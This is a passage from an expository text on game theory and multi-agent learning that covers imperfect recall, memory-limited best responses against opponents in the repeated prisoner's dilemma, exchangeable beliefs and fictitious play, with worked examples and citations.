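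Some agents have to forget for reasons other than limited storage. Tewolde and colleagues mention Vincent Conitzer's example of an AI driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious error. The assistant needs to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to keep information about the person, so it can't use earlier encounters to learn the driver's hidden type.

Forgetting its own moves does much less harm to an agent that plans alone. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, study players with "A-loss recall", who may forget what they did but not what they observed. If such a player follows a deterministic plan, it can work out its past moves from the plan, so it loses nothing by forgetting them. The same reasoning applies to the modelling agent, whose belief depends only on the states and the opponents' moves. The penalty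 taker also forgets only a past move, but this hurts it because a deterministic plan would make its kicks predictable and easy to save.

Perfect recall can't hurt an agent whose opponents have fixed policies, since the agent can ignore what it remembers. It can hurt when others respond to how they expect the agent to act. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, an investment bot can cheat a customer either during a free trial, when cheating gains little, or afterwards, when it holds the customer's money. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it does best to be honest throughout, and the customer invests. If it has perfect recall, it will be honest in the trial and cheat later. The customer foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both worse off.

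### The complexity of planning with imperfect recall

Planning is harder for a forgetful agent relative to the size of the game tree, even though it has fewer situations to plan for. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a single player with perfect recall can find an optimal plan in polynomial time. With imperfect recall, deciding whether a plan can earn a given amount is NP-hard, even if the player has just one information set and the tree is three moves deep. The expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities, as with the driver's $4p - 3p^2$. Any polynomial can arise in this way, and maximising polynomials is hard in general.

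This is consistent with the earlier result that planning with full history is PSPACE-complete for fixed-length matches. The running time here is polynomial in the number of nodes in the tree, which grows exponentially with the length of the match.

The difficulty of planning depends on what the player forgets. A single player who forgets only their own moves can still plan in polynomial time. Gimbert and colleagues prove that any game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game in which players forget only their own moves, and they give an algorithm for finding the smallest one. That game can be exponentially larger than the original, as expected if planning in the original is NP-hard.

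The problem is harder when opponents also optimise. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists, even approximately, is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Carminati and colleagues obtain the same complexity class for two players with opposed interests who both forget and use behavioural strategies. With mixed strategies, the problem is complete for $\Delta_2^P$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. They also give a method for converting such a game into one with perfect recall, and the method is fast when a player can forget only a little. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that even checking whether a game with imperfect recall has certain properties that would make its equilibria better behaved is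 hard.

### Substitutes for the full history

Deliberate forgetting can still be useful. According to Tewolde and colleagues (2024), it was a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker. A program that drops unimportant details of earlier rounds can use the resources it saves to model the current round more precisely.

The simplest substitute for a full history is a window of recent rounds. Against the coins with biases 0.6 and 0.4, a window of nine rounds already earned most of what full recall would. Another substitute is a running average. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that a player can estimate an opponent's strategy without storing each action:

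$$\text{new average} = \text{old average} + \frac{\text{latest action} - \text{old average}}{\text{number of actions seen}}.$$

The agent can represent each opponent action as a vector with 1 in that action's position and 0 elsewhere, and keep a running average of these vectors for each state. From this average and a counter of visits to the state, it can recover the action counts that its belief about a stationary opponent depends on. If the opponent changes its strategy, the average adjusts more slowly as visits accumulate, because each new action gets less weight.

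*Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) replaces the history with a finite-state machine. The opponent follows one of $n$ known stationary policies and may switch between them with known probabilities, but never reacts to the agent. Each machine state $m$ has a fixed belief $b(m)$ over the policies, and the machine moves to its next state after each observed game state and opponent action.

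Let $b_\sigma$ be the exact belief after a sequence of observations $\sigma$, and $m_\sigma$ the machine's state at that point. The machine is $\lambda$-consistent if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| b_i(m_\sigma) - b_{\sigma,i} \big| \le \lambda \quad \text{for every possible sequence } \sigma.$$

There are infinitely many sequences, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues check single transitions instead. Whenever the exact belief is within $\lambda$ of $b(m)$, the updated belief after the next observation must be within $\lambda$ of the belief at the machine's new state. If every transition passes this test, the error never exceeds $\lambda$, however long the match. A standard constraint solver can do the check.

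Their example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that switches among four policies. An eight-state machine failed the test for $\lambda = 0.25$, and their algorithm found an 11-state machine that passed. A gap of 0.25 means that the machine puts at most 12.5 percentage points of probability on the wrong policies. Combining the machine with the game gives an ordinary finite MDP whose optimal value is within a constant times $\lambda$ of the value with full recall. In tests on recordings of cataract surgery and furniture assembly, policies built this way predicted the next tool or action from more than 30 options with up to 40% accuracy.

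The algorithm doesn't always succeed. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues guarantee a finite machine for every $\lambda$ if the opponent switches often enough. For the coins with biases 0.6 and 0.4, their condition is that the opponent switches with probability above 3/11, or about 27%, after every round. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the rock-paper-scissors opponent doesn't meet the corresponding threshold. Switching helps because it makes old evidence less informative. If the opponent switches with probability 0.1 after each round, the agent's belief in the 0.6 type never exceeds 0.77, no matter how many heads it has seen.

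If the opponent never switches, as Zhu and Lin assume, no finite machine for these coins can be $\lambda$-consistent with $\lambda$ below 1. A finite machine given only heads must eventually repeat its states, so it is in the same state after some number $N$ of heads and after $N + 2G$ heads, for arbitrarily large $G$. If $N + G$ tails follow, tails are $G$ ahead in the first case and heads are $G$ ahead in the second. The exact beliefs are then nearly certain in opposite directions, but the machine is in the same state in both cases. A one-state machine whose belief is always one half does no worse by this standard. Such sequences are extremely unlikely, which is why a window of nine coins can do well in practice while failing the worst-case test.

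Neural networks learn what to keep instead of following a designer's rule. A recurrent network carries a fixed-length list of numbers from one step to the next, and training determines how each observation changes it. A transformer takes the recent rounds as input, up to a maximum length, and learns which of them matter for the next action. In longer matches, it follows a $K$-memory policy with a large $K$. Neither design has a bound like the one for $\lambda$-consistent machines, and Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues point out that earlier finite-memory controllers for POMDPs have no such guarantee either. A designer can still test a network on small games with known answers, such as the game with coins of biases 0.6 and 0.4, where counting every coin earns about twice as much as following the last one.

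## What counts as the state when a game is repeated?

An agent that keeps only a short record, such as the last few rounds, can treat that record as part of the state. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, so which policies count as Markov depends on what the designer includes in the state.

The simplest repeated game has a single state, so a stationary opponent uses the same action probabilities in every round. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022) calls such strategies unconditional and notes that a player without memory can use only these. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. The agent expects $3q$ from cooperating and $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$ from defecting. Defecting earns $1 + q$ more and has no effect on later rounds, so the best response is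 always to defect, even against an opponent who cooperates every time.

At the other extreme, the state could be the whole history. Zhu and Lin point out that any opponent policy then induces a valid MDP, since a history contains everything the opponent could react to. Every policy is Markov under this definition, so assuming that the opponent is Markov excludes nothing. The agent also never visits the same state twice, so it can't apply what it learned in one state to another.

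### Tit-for-tat as part of the environment

If the state is the outcome of the last round, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stochastic game with five states, one for each possible outcome and one for the start of the match. Tit-for-tat, which was not Markov in the one-state game, is now a stationary policy, although it plays the same way.

Against tit-for-tat, the agent can plan with two states, because the opponent's next move depends only on the agent's last move. In state $c$ the opponent is about to cooperate, and in state $d$ it is about to defect. The match starts in $c$.

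| State | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | earns 3, stays in $c$ | earns 5, moves to $d$ |
| $d$ | earns 0, moves to $c$ | earns 1, stays in $d$ |

The Bellman equations are

$$V(c) = \max\{3 + \gamma V(c),\; 5 + \gamma V(d)\}, \qquad V(d) = \max\{\gamma V(c),\; 1 + \gamma V(d)\}.$$

This MDP has four deterministic stationary policies. Always cooperating earns $3/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating in $c$ and defecting in $d$ earns the same, because the agent never leaves $c$. Always defecting earns $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting in $c$ and cooperating in $d$ earns alternating rewards of 5 and 0, for a total of $5/(1-\gamma^2)$.

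An agent that always defects and one that alternates both earn 5 in the first round and then move to $d$. From there, defecting forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and alternating is worth $5\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. Defecting is better if $1 + \gamma > 5\gamma$, which means $\gamma < 1/4$. Always cooperating is at least as good as alternating if $3(1+\gamma) \ge 5$, which means $\gamma \ge 2/3$. The best response is therefore to always defect when $\gamma$ is below 1/4, alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate when it is 2/3 or higher.

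| $\gamma$ | Always defect | Alternate | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **5.25** | 5.21 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | **6.67** | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 14.00 | 26.32 | **30.00** |

If $\gamma$ is the probability that the match continues after each round, cooperating is best when the match lasts at least three rounds on average. If the match has a known last round, the state must also include the time step. In a match of ten undiscounted rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32, compared with 30 for cooperating in every round.

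Putting the last round into the state also makes the best-response requirement stricter, because a best response must be optimal from every state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself in a match that starts with mutual cooperation. But suppose the opponent defected by mistake in the last round, while the agent cooperated. The opponent will cooperate next, so the agent could earn 30 from here by continuing to cooperate. Tit-for-tat copies the mistaken defection, which starts an alternation between defection and cooperation worth only 26.32.

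Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all 16 deterministic 1-memory policies against this stricter standard. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, only two policies are best responses to themselves under their conditions, except at isolated values of $\gamma$ where a player is indifferent. Always defecting qualifies for any $\gamma$, and Grim, which cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation, qualifies if $\gamma > 1/2$. Win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round, qualifies for some other payoffs, such as 6, 4, 1 and 0 with $\gamma > 2/3$.

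### Why $K$ rounds are enough against $K$-memory opponents

The same construction works for any stochastic game in which the agent knows its opponents' policies and none of them looks back more than $K$ rounds. Let $w_t$ be the record of the last $K$ rounds, or of all rounds so far if there have been fewer, and let the new state be $x_t = (w_t, s_t)$. For any history $h_t$,

$$\Pr(a_{-i}, s' \mid h_t, a_i) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid w_t, s_t)\, T(s' \mid s_t, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

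The agent updates the record $w_t$ by adding the latest round and dropping the oldest round if the record then has more than $K$. The new state $x_{t+1}$ therefore depends on the past only through $x_t$ and the agent's action. Averaging over the opponents' actions gives an ordinary MDP with finitely many states.

The earlier proof that no history-dependent policy can beat the greedy one applies to this MDP with $x$ in place of $s$. The greedy policy is a deterministic function of the last $K$ rounds and the current state, so a $K$-memory policy is a best response among all policies. Setting $K = 0$ gives the result for stationary opponents. If the opponents' memories differ in length, Zhu and Lin show that the agent needs to remember only as many rounds as the opponent with the longest memory.

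*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) gives a shorter argument for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent remembers $n$ rounds, with $n > K$, and write the Bellman equation for its values. The opponent ignores the oldest of these rounds, and the agent will have forgotten it before its next decision. Nothing on the right-hand side of the equation depends on that round, so the value on the left doesn't either. The agent can therefore ignore it, and repeating the argument removes one round at a time until only $K$ are left.

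It follows that two $K$-memory policies that are best responses to each other remain so when both players may use longer memories. Ueda gives new 2-memory examples, including a delayed version of Grim that cooperates only if both players cooperated two rounds ago. Two players who use it in effect play two separate Grim matches, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds. Consecutive rounds of each match are two steps apart, so the discount factor is $\gamma^2$, and the condition $\gamma > 1/2$ for Grim becomes $\gamma^2 > 1/2$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.71.

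A summary shorter than the window may fail as a state even if it predicts the opponent's next move. In Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, some opponents react only to how many of the agent's last $n$ moves were cooperative. This count predicts the opponent's next move, but not the next count. If the agent cooperated once in the last two rounds and cooperates again, the new count is 2 if the earlier cooperation was in the last round and 1 if it was in the round before. The agent has to keep the whole sequence of $n$ moves to know whether the move leaving the window was cooperative.

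Learning quickly becomes harder as the window gets longer. Banerjee and Peng (2005), in *Efficient Learning of Multi-step Best Response*, use the window as the state for learning against opponents who react to recent play. With two players and two actions each, a window of $w$ rounds can contain $4^w$ different records, which is about a million for ten rounds. Their algorithm doesn't have to visit all of them, but it works well only if the designer can specify in advance which records a good policy tends to reach.

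The theorem also gives no method for finding a best response to an opponent whose policy the agent doesn't know. Banerjee and Peng cite an example by Fortnow and Whang in which the opponent makes the move the agent wants only if the agent's last $w$ moves match a secret pattern. An agent that knows the pattern needs only $w$ rounds of memory, but finding the pattern may take more than a thousand rounds when $w = 10$, which may not be worthwhile in a short match.

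### Averaging over what the agent forgets

There is also a way to shorten the memory of any given policy, whether or not it is a best response. Suppose the agent follows a history-dependent policy $\sigma$ and its opponents have known $K$-memory policies. Split the history before the current state into the last $K$ rounds, $w$, and everything earlier, $g$. An agent that remembers only $w$ and the current state $s$ can average over the forgotten part:

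$$\pi(a \mid w, s) = \sum_g \Pr(g \mid w, s)\, \sigma(a \mid g, w, s).$$

The probabilities must be conditional on what the agent still remembers. Zhu and Lin's proof of the $K$-memory theorem uses the same average but weights each $g$ by its unconditional probability $\Pr(g)$, which gives the wrong answer in general.

For example, an opponent in matching pennies might show heads in the first round and then copy the agent's previous coin. The agent tosses a coin in the first round and shows the same side in every later round. The first round is worth 0 on average, and after that the coins always match, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent's expected discounted return is 9.

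Suppose the agent can remember only one round. If its last coin was heads, its forgotten first coin must also have been heads, so under the conditional average it shows heads again. It plays as before and earns 9. With unconditional weights, the forgotten first coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, whatever the agent showed last. From the third round on, the agent would toss a coin in every round and match the opponent only half the time. It would earn 0.9, all of it in the second round. The theorem still holds, because the proof based on the enlarged state doesn't use these weights.

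The correct conditional probabilities can change from round to round, and the averaged policy then depends on the step number as well as the window. The agent that loops twice and then stops, from the discussion of occupancy, is an example with $K = 0$. Averaging separately at each step reproduces the plan exactly, but only if the agent knows the step number. To avoid needing the step number, the agent can pool the histories from all time steps, weighting those at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ times their probability. This is the occupancy construction applied to the enlarged state, and it gives a $K$-memory policy with the same expected return from the same start.

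### Does a longer memory ever help?

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, claim that a player with a longer memory has no advantage over one with a shorter memory. They consider a game that two players repeat indefinitely, with long-run average payoffs instead of discounted ones. For any policy the player with the longer memory uses, there is a policy with the shorter memory that gives both players the same scores.

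Their proof uses the correct weights. Let $H_0$ be the recent history that both players remember and $H_1$ the older history that only one of them remembers. Given $H_0$ and $H_1$, the players choose their moves $x$ and $y$ independently, and the forgetful player's move doesn't depend on $H_1$. Therefore

$$\sum_{H_1} P(x \mid H_0)\, P(y \mid H_0, H_1)\, P(H_1 \mid H_0) = P(x \mid H_0)\, P(y \mid H_0),$$

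where $P(y \mid H_0)$ is the longer-memory policy averaged over $H_1$ with weights $P(H_1 \mid H_0)$. Press and Dyson compare the older history to a random number generator, since the forgetful player can't respond to it except as noise.

Their paper also contains a striking example of an opponent that no amount of memory can outplay. This opponent remembers one round and cooperates with the following probabilities:

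| Last round | Probability that the opponent cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the agent does, the opponent's long-run average score exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as the agent's does. Press and Dyson prove that this holds even if the agent changes its policy from one round to the next. The agent's best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives it about 1.91 per round and the opponent about 3.73.

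But the equivalent short-memory policy depends on the opponent. The weights $P(H_1 \mid H_0)$ describe the histories that arise in play against that opponent, and Press and Dyson note that a player has to play or simulate the game for long enough to compute them. If the agent doesn't know which of several opponents it faces, the equivalent short-memory policy may be different for each one.

An agent that follows the majority of all past flips eventually earns 0.2 per round against a coin with bias 0.6 or 0.4. In the long run, it could earn the same by always showing heads against the first coin or always showing tails against the second. But no single memoryless policy earns 0.2 against both, because whatever it earns against one it loses against the other.

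The proof fails where it replaces $P(x \mid H_0, H_1)$ with $P(x \mid H_0)$, because the older history is evidence of the opponent's type. This is why the longer-memory policies in Glynatsi and Knight's experiment could do better against pairs of 1-memory opponents. Knowing the type can also matter for Press and Dyson's strategies. According to *The Art of War* (2015), Adami and Hintze found that these strategies are generally unstable under evolution, but can be effective if a player can identify its opponents and adjust to their types.

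### Cooperation with $n$ rounds of memory

An agent doesn't benefit from remembering more than $K$ rounds against a known $K$-memory opponent, but giving the opponent a longer memory can change which response is best. Glynatsi and colleagues study this in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates pays a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. Players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. A reactive-$n$ strategy chooses its move based only on the other player's last $n$ moves. Glynatsi and colleagues call such a strategy a partner if it never defects first and no one can earn more against it than by always cooperating.

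The choice of state leaves only a small set of deviations to check, whereas checking every possible one would be impossible. Since a reactive-$n$ opponent looks only at the agent's last $n$ moves, those moves are a sufficient state, just as the agent's own last move was against tit-for-tat. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that some best response is a deterministic function of these $n$ moves. Such a policy eventually repeats a fixed cycle of moves. For $n = 2$ there are 16 such policies, and only two matter in the donation game: always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation.

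Suppose that $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round. Let $p_{DD}$ be the probability that the opponent cooperates after two defections, and let $p_{CD}$ and $p_{DC}$ be the probabilities after one cooperation and one defection, in the order given. Always defecting earns $2p_{DD}$ per round, which is at most 1 if

$$p_{DD} \le 0.5.$$

Over two rounds, alternating earns $2(p_{CD} + p_{DC}) - 1$, while always cooperating earns 2. Alternating is therefore no better if

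$$\frac{p_{CD} + p_{DC}}{2} \le 0.75.$$

A reactive-2 strategy that always cooperates after two cooperations is a partner exactly when it satisfies both conditions. Tit-for-two-tats fails the second condition. It defects only after two defections in a row, so it always cooperates with a player who alternates between cooperation and defection. That player earns 3 every two rounds instead of 2.

For longer memories the number of conditions grows, but there is a simple rule for strategies that react only to the number of defections. If the other player defected $k$ times in the last $n$ rounds, a partner may cooperate with probability at most

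$$1 - \frac{k}{n} \cdot \frac{c}{b}.$$

With a memory of ten rounds and $b = 2c$, each remembered defection lowers this limit by 0.05. The strategies remain in equilibrium even if the other player can use a longer memory, as expected from the $K$-memory theorem.

Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated evolution in populations of 100 players, in which random new strategies appeared and successful ones tended to spread. Cooperation was common only when partner strategies evolved. Longer memories led to more cooperation, but the effect was much weaker among reactive strategies that only count defections. The evolved strategies with two rounds of memory usually punished a defection in the last round more than one in the round before. The equilibrium conditions don't require this, since they restrict only the average of $p_{CD}$ and $p_{DC}$. Glynatsi and colleagues attribute this pattern to small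 imperfections, because a strategy that cooperates only 99% of the time after full cooperation resists invaders better if it punishes immediately.

### A test that the agent can't undo

When the agent doesn't know the opponent's type, some moves reveal it but also change how the opponent will play from then on. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or plays Grim. Both types cooperate as long as the agent does, so the agent's belief about the type never changes. The agent can only find out which type it faces by defecting, but a Grim opponent will then defect for the rest of the match.

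Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent cooperates unconditionally, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Always cooperating earns 30. If the agent defects in the first round, it learns the opponent's type and should keep defecting whichever type it is.

| Agent's choice | Unconditional cooperator | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Defect from the first round | 50 | 14 |

Defecting earns $50p + 14(1 - p) = 14 + 36p$ on average, which is at least 30 if $p \ge 4/9$. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing while it cooperates and faces the same choice next round. For other discount factors above 1/2, defecting is at least as good as cooperating if $p \ge 1 - 1/(2\gamma)$. This threshold approaches 1/2 as the agent becomes more patient. Below $\gamma = 1/2$, the agent should defect even if it is certain that the opponent plays Grim.

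If the other possible type is tit-for-tat instead of Grim, the agent can restore cooperation after a defection. It can defect in the first round and cooperate in the second, when the opponent's move reveals its type. Tit-for-tat retaliates in the second round, and mutual cooperation resumes in the third. The agent then earns $5 + 0 + 0.81 \times 30 = 29.3$, only 0.7 less than the 30 it would earn by always cooperating. If the opponent cooperates in the second round, it is an unconditional cooperator, and the agent can defect from the third round on, which earns $5 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 50 = 48.2$. The test is worthwhile if $48.2p + 29.3(1 - p) \ge 30$, which holds when $p$ is at least about 0.037. The agent should therefore test an opponent who might play tit-for-tat even if it thinks unconditional cooperation is quite unlikely, but it should be much more careful with an opponent who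 might play Grim.

The approximate planner QMDP, which assumes that the agent will know the opponent's type after its current move, is too cautious here. It values cooperating at $48p + 30(1-p)$, because it expects to cooperate once and then respond perfectly to the opponent's type. It correctly values defecting at $14 + 36p$, so it defects only if $p \ge 8/9$. With $p = 2/3$, it cooperates in every round and earns 30, although it expects 42 at every step. Defecting would have earned 38 on average. An agent that judges its moves by their long-run effects on both its knowledge and its payoffs avoids this mistake. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, designed such an agent, which keeps a probability distribution over models of its opponent.

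Irreversible moves are also a problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, converges to the right values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Against Grim this is impossible within one match, because the state after mutual cooperation can't occur again once either player has defected. Ueda notes that a tiny probability of mistakes in the opponent's play solves the problem, since the opponent then sometimes cooperates by accident. Grim is a counterexample to Banerjee and Peng's claim that a suitable policy can take the learner from any recent record to any other within $w$ rounds. Their algorithm restarts by switching to a new opponent, which the modelling agent can't do in the middle of a match.

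Banerjee and Peng also discuss an opponent that punishes greed in the first round. In the game of contract, the agent earns 1 if both players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. The opponent chooses 1 in the first round, and later only if the last $w$ rounds include one in which it chose 1 and the agent chose 0. If the agent chooses 1 in the first round, it earns 1 and then nothing, because the opponent never chooses 1 again. If the agent instead chooses 0 in the first round and every $w$ rounds after that, it earns 1 in all the other rounds. With $w = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted total is 6.31.

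## What does it exclude to assume that opponents are fixed and do not learn?

The types that Zhu and Lin's modelling agent considers exclude Grim and the opponent who punishes greed in the game of contract, because both react to what the agent did earlier. The restriction to fixed, non-learning opponents combines five assumptions, and an opponent may break one without breaking the others.

| Assumption | Behaviour it excludes | What the agent gains |
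|---|---|---|
| The odds of each action depend only on the current state | Reciprocity, punishment, reputation, teaching | It can ignore the effect of its own moves on how the opponent will later act in a given state |
| The odds don't drift with time | Fatigue, growing impatience | It can pool early and late observations |
| The opponent chooses its policy before the match and keeps it | Switching | Old evidence about the type stays valid |
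| The policy is on the agent's list and has positive prior probability | Anything the designer didn't think of | Its predictions become accurate |
| Opponents act independently, given the state | Collusion, joint plans | It can keep a separate belief about each opponent |

The first assumption excludes the most. If the state includes the fence between the gardens, a stationary neighbour may refuse to lend tools while the fence is broken, but can't hold a grudge once someone has mended it. The neighbour also can't be generous at first to show what cooperation would bring.

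Fatigue can change an opponent's strategy without any learning, so it violates only the assumption that opponents are fixed. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.8 for 50 rounds and with probability 0.2 after that. An agent that follows the majority of all past coins earns about 0.6 per round before the change. It then loses about 0.6 per round for another 50 rounds, because the count of tails takes that long to catch up with the count of heads. If the agent gives each coin 10% less weight than the one after it, it recovers in about seven rounds, but its estimate of a steady opponent's odds never becomes more precise than an average of 19 coins. Albrecht and Stone describe a method for games such as poker that discounts old observations in this way.

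The third assumption fixes when the opponent chooses its policy, but the opponent may still know which agent it will face. If the opponent in matching pennies knows that the agent always opens with heads and then copies the opponent's first coin, it can choose "always tails", and the agent earns 8 instead of the 9 it expected. The prior over types is then correct only for the policy that the agent used when opponents chose theirs.

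If the fourth assumption fails, the agent may not notice. Suppose it considers only coins with biases 0.6 and 0.4, but the opponent alternates between heads and tails. The number of heads minus the number of tails is always 1 or 0, so the agent's belief in the 0.6 type moves between 0.6 and 0.5. If the agent follows the majority and tosses a coin at ties, its expected discounted total is −4.74 with $\gamma = 0.9$, whereas predicting the alternation from the second round on would earn 9. Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another, and both give a head followed by a tail the same probability, 0.24. Albrecht and Stone list this as a weakness of type-based methods, since the agent's beliefs can't show that every type on its list is wrong. Two consecutive coins would agree 52% of the time under either type but never agree for this opponent, so the agent could detect the error with a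 separate check that counts how often they agree.

An agent that models its opponents separately can also miss collusion between them. Suppose two opponents each show heads half the time but always show the same side, and the agent bets on whether their coins will match. Its separate models correctly predict that each opponent shows heads half the time, but it wrongly expects the coins to match only half the time. Albrecht and Stone note that researchers on robot soccer model whole teams for this reason. They also point out that independent opponents may still react to each other's earlier actions.

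Zhu and Lin also need the opponents' types to be independent of one another, because their agent keeps a separate belief about each opponent's type. If two cars run the same software, seeing one give way is evidence about the other, but an agent with separate beliefs ignores that evidence.

### When the order of events doesn't matter

In a game with one state, the assumption that the agent's belief is exchangeable can replace the first three assumptions. A belief is exchangeable if reordering a sequence of moves never changes the sequence's probability. For example, an agent that considers biases of 0.6 and 0.4 equally likely assigns probability 0.12 to each of the sequences heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

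In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable belief about an endless sequence of coins is a belief about one coin of unknown bias. For any particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

$$\Pr(\text{sequence}) = \int_0^1 p^h (1-p)^t \, d\mu(p),$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the bias $p$. An agent that considers the order of the opponent's moves irrelevant therefore predicts those moves exactly as if the opponent had drawn a bias from $\mu$ before the match and kept it. The designer doesn't have to believe that such a draw took place.

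An exchangeable belief about the opponent's plays is guaranteed to be a mixture of biased coins only if the sequence of plays is infinite. An opponent who holds one red and one black card and plays them in random order is equally likely to play red-black or black-red. This belief is exchangeable, but no mixture of biased coins produces it, because two tosses of the same coin match at least half the time, while the two cards never match. In a stochastic game, the cards left in the opponent's hand would be part of the state.

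De Finetti's theorem is also about a sequence that the agent only watches. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies copies the agent's previous coin, and the agent tosses a fair coin in every round. The opponent's coins look exactly like fair tosses, so their order carries no information. But the agent could earn 1 in every round from the second on by always showing heads. To plan as if the opponent were stationary, the agent must also assume that the opponent's odds would stay the same if the agent played differently.

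Persi Diaconis and David Freedman extended the theorem to Markov chains in 1980. In their version, the probability of a sequence may depend on where it starts and on how often each element follows each other element, but on nothing else. Take three sequences of five coins:

- heads, tails, heads, heads, tails
- heads, heads, tails, heads, tails
- heads, heads, heads, tails, tails

Suppose an agent believes that two sequences of an opponent's coin choices are equally likely whenever they start with the same side and each side follows each other side, or itself, equally often. The sequences HHTHT and HTHHT must then have the same probability, because in both of them heads follows heads once, tails follows heads twice, and heads follows tails once. A sequence with different counts, such as HHHTT, may have a different probability even though it also contains three heads and two tails. Diaconis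 and Freedman proved that such a belief is a mixture of Markov chains, provided that the sequence is certain to keep returning to its starting point. An agent with this belief acts as if the opponent's next coin depended on its last one in some fixed but unknown way. The same reasoning applies to games with several states if the modelling agent's own policy is stationary, because the states and joint actions then form a Markov chain for each combination of types.

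Pooling helps when observations are scarce. After 100 rounds against a fair coin, an agent that pools them all estimates the probability of heads with a standard error of 0.05. If it lets the probability depend on the last five coins, it must estimate 32 cases from about three observations each, and the standard error rises to about 0.28. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that use the data to choose how much to pool. One of them, by Chakraborty and Stone, estimates the probabilities for records of several lengths and uses the shortest record whose predictions are close enough to those of the longest.

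### A learning algorithm is also a fixed rule

Assuming that an opponent is fixed does not by itself exclude learning, because an opponent can learn by following a fixed rule. For example, suppose an opponent in matching pennies wants the coins to differ and estimates the agent's odds from the agent's past coins. It shows tails if the agent has shown more heads than tails so far, and heads otherwise. This opponent learns in every round, but its rule is a function from histories to actions that never changes.

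Kang (2026) notes in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that an agent that updates its beliefs still follows a fixed rule, because its prior, its update rule and its way of choosing actions together determine what it does in every possible history. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the rule gives probabilities over actions instead of single actions. An algorithm that carries what it has learned from one match to the next also follows a fixed rule, provided that the history includes the earlier matches.

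Assuming that an opponent follows some fixed rule on histories rules out very little. It excludes changes from outside the game, such as a manufacturer updating a car's software mid-journey. The further requirement that the rule ignore the history excludes learning, along with strategies such as Grim and tit-for-tat, which respond to past play without estimating anything.

An agent that knows the learning opponent's rule can win every round. In the first round, both show heads. In the second, the opponent expects heads and shows tails, so the agent shows tails too. Continuing this way earns the agent a discounted total of 10. An agent that considers only stationary types would see the opponent show heads half the time and conclude that it faces a fair coin, against which no policy earns more than 0.

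### When everyone assumes that the others are fixed

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that considers only stationary types always defects, since defecting is the best response to every such type. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two such agents earn 10 each instead of the 30 they would earn by cooperating. Their beliefs are correct, because each faces an opponent who always defects. But the assumption that opponents are stationary is true only because both agents make it, and it removes their only reason to cooperate.

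In most games, agents that model each other as stationary are wrong. The oldest example is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. The opponent in the last example uses this rule. Suppose the modelling agent uses it too, and both players show heads when the counts are tied. In the first 45 rounds, the opponent shows runs of 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails and 17 heads, and each later run is 4 coins longer than the one before. The agent wins 25 of these rounds and loses 20.

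Over time, the share of heads approaches one half for both players, which is the equilibrium of matching pennies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, but Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the frequencies cycle forever. Even when the frequencies converge, the play itself may look nothing like equilibrium. Both players look only at the totals, so they miss that expecting the opponent to repeat its last coin would have been right in 40 of the 44 rounds after the first.

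The error can do much more harm. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and each chooses the north or the south wall. They earn 1 each if they choose different walls and 0 if they collide, and they play repeatedly until the match ends. Both use fictitious play, and both start with a slight expectation, weighted as half an observation, that the other will choose north.

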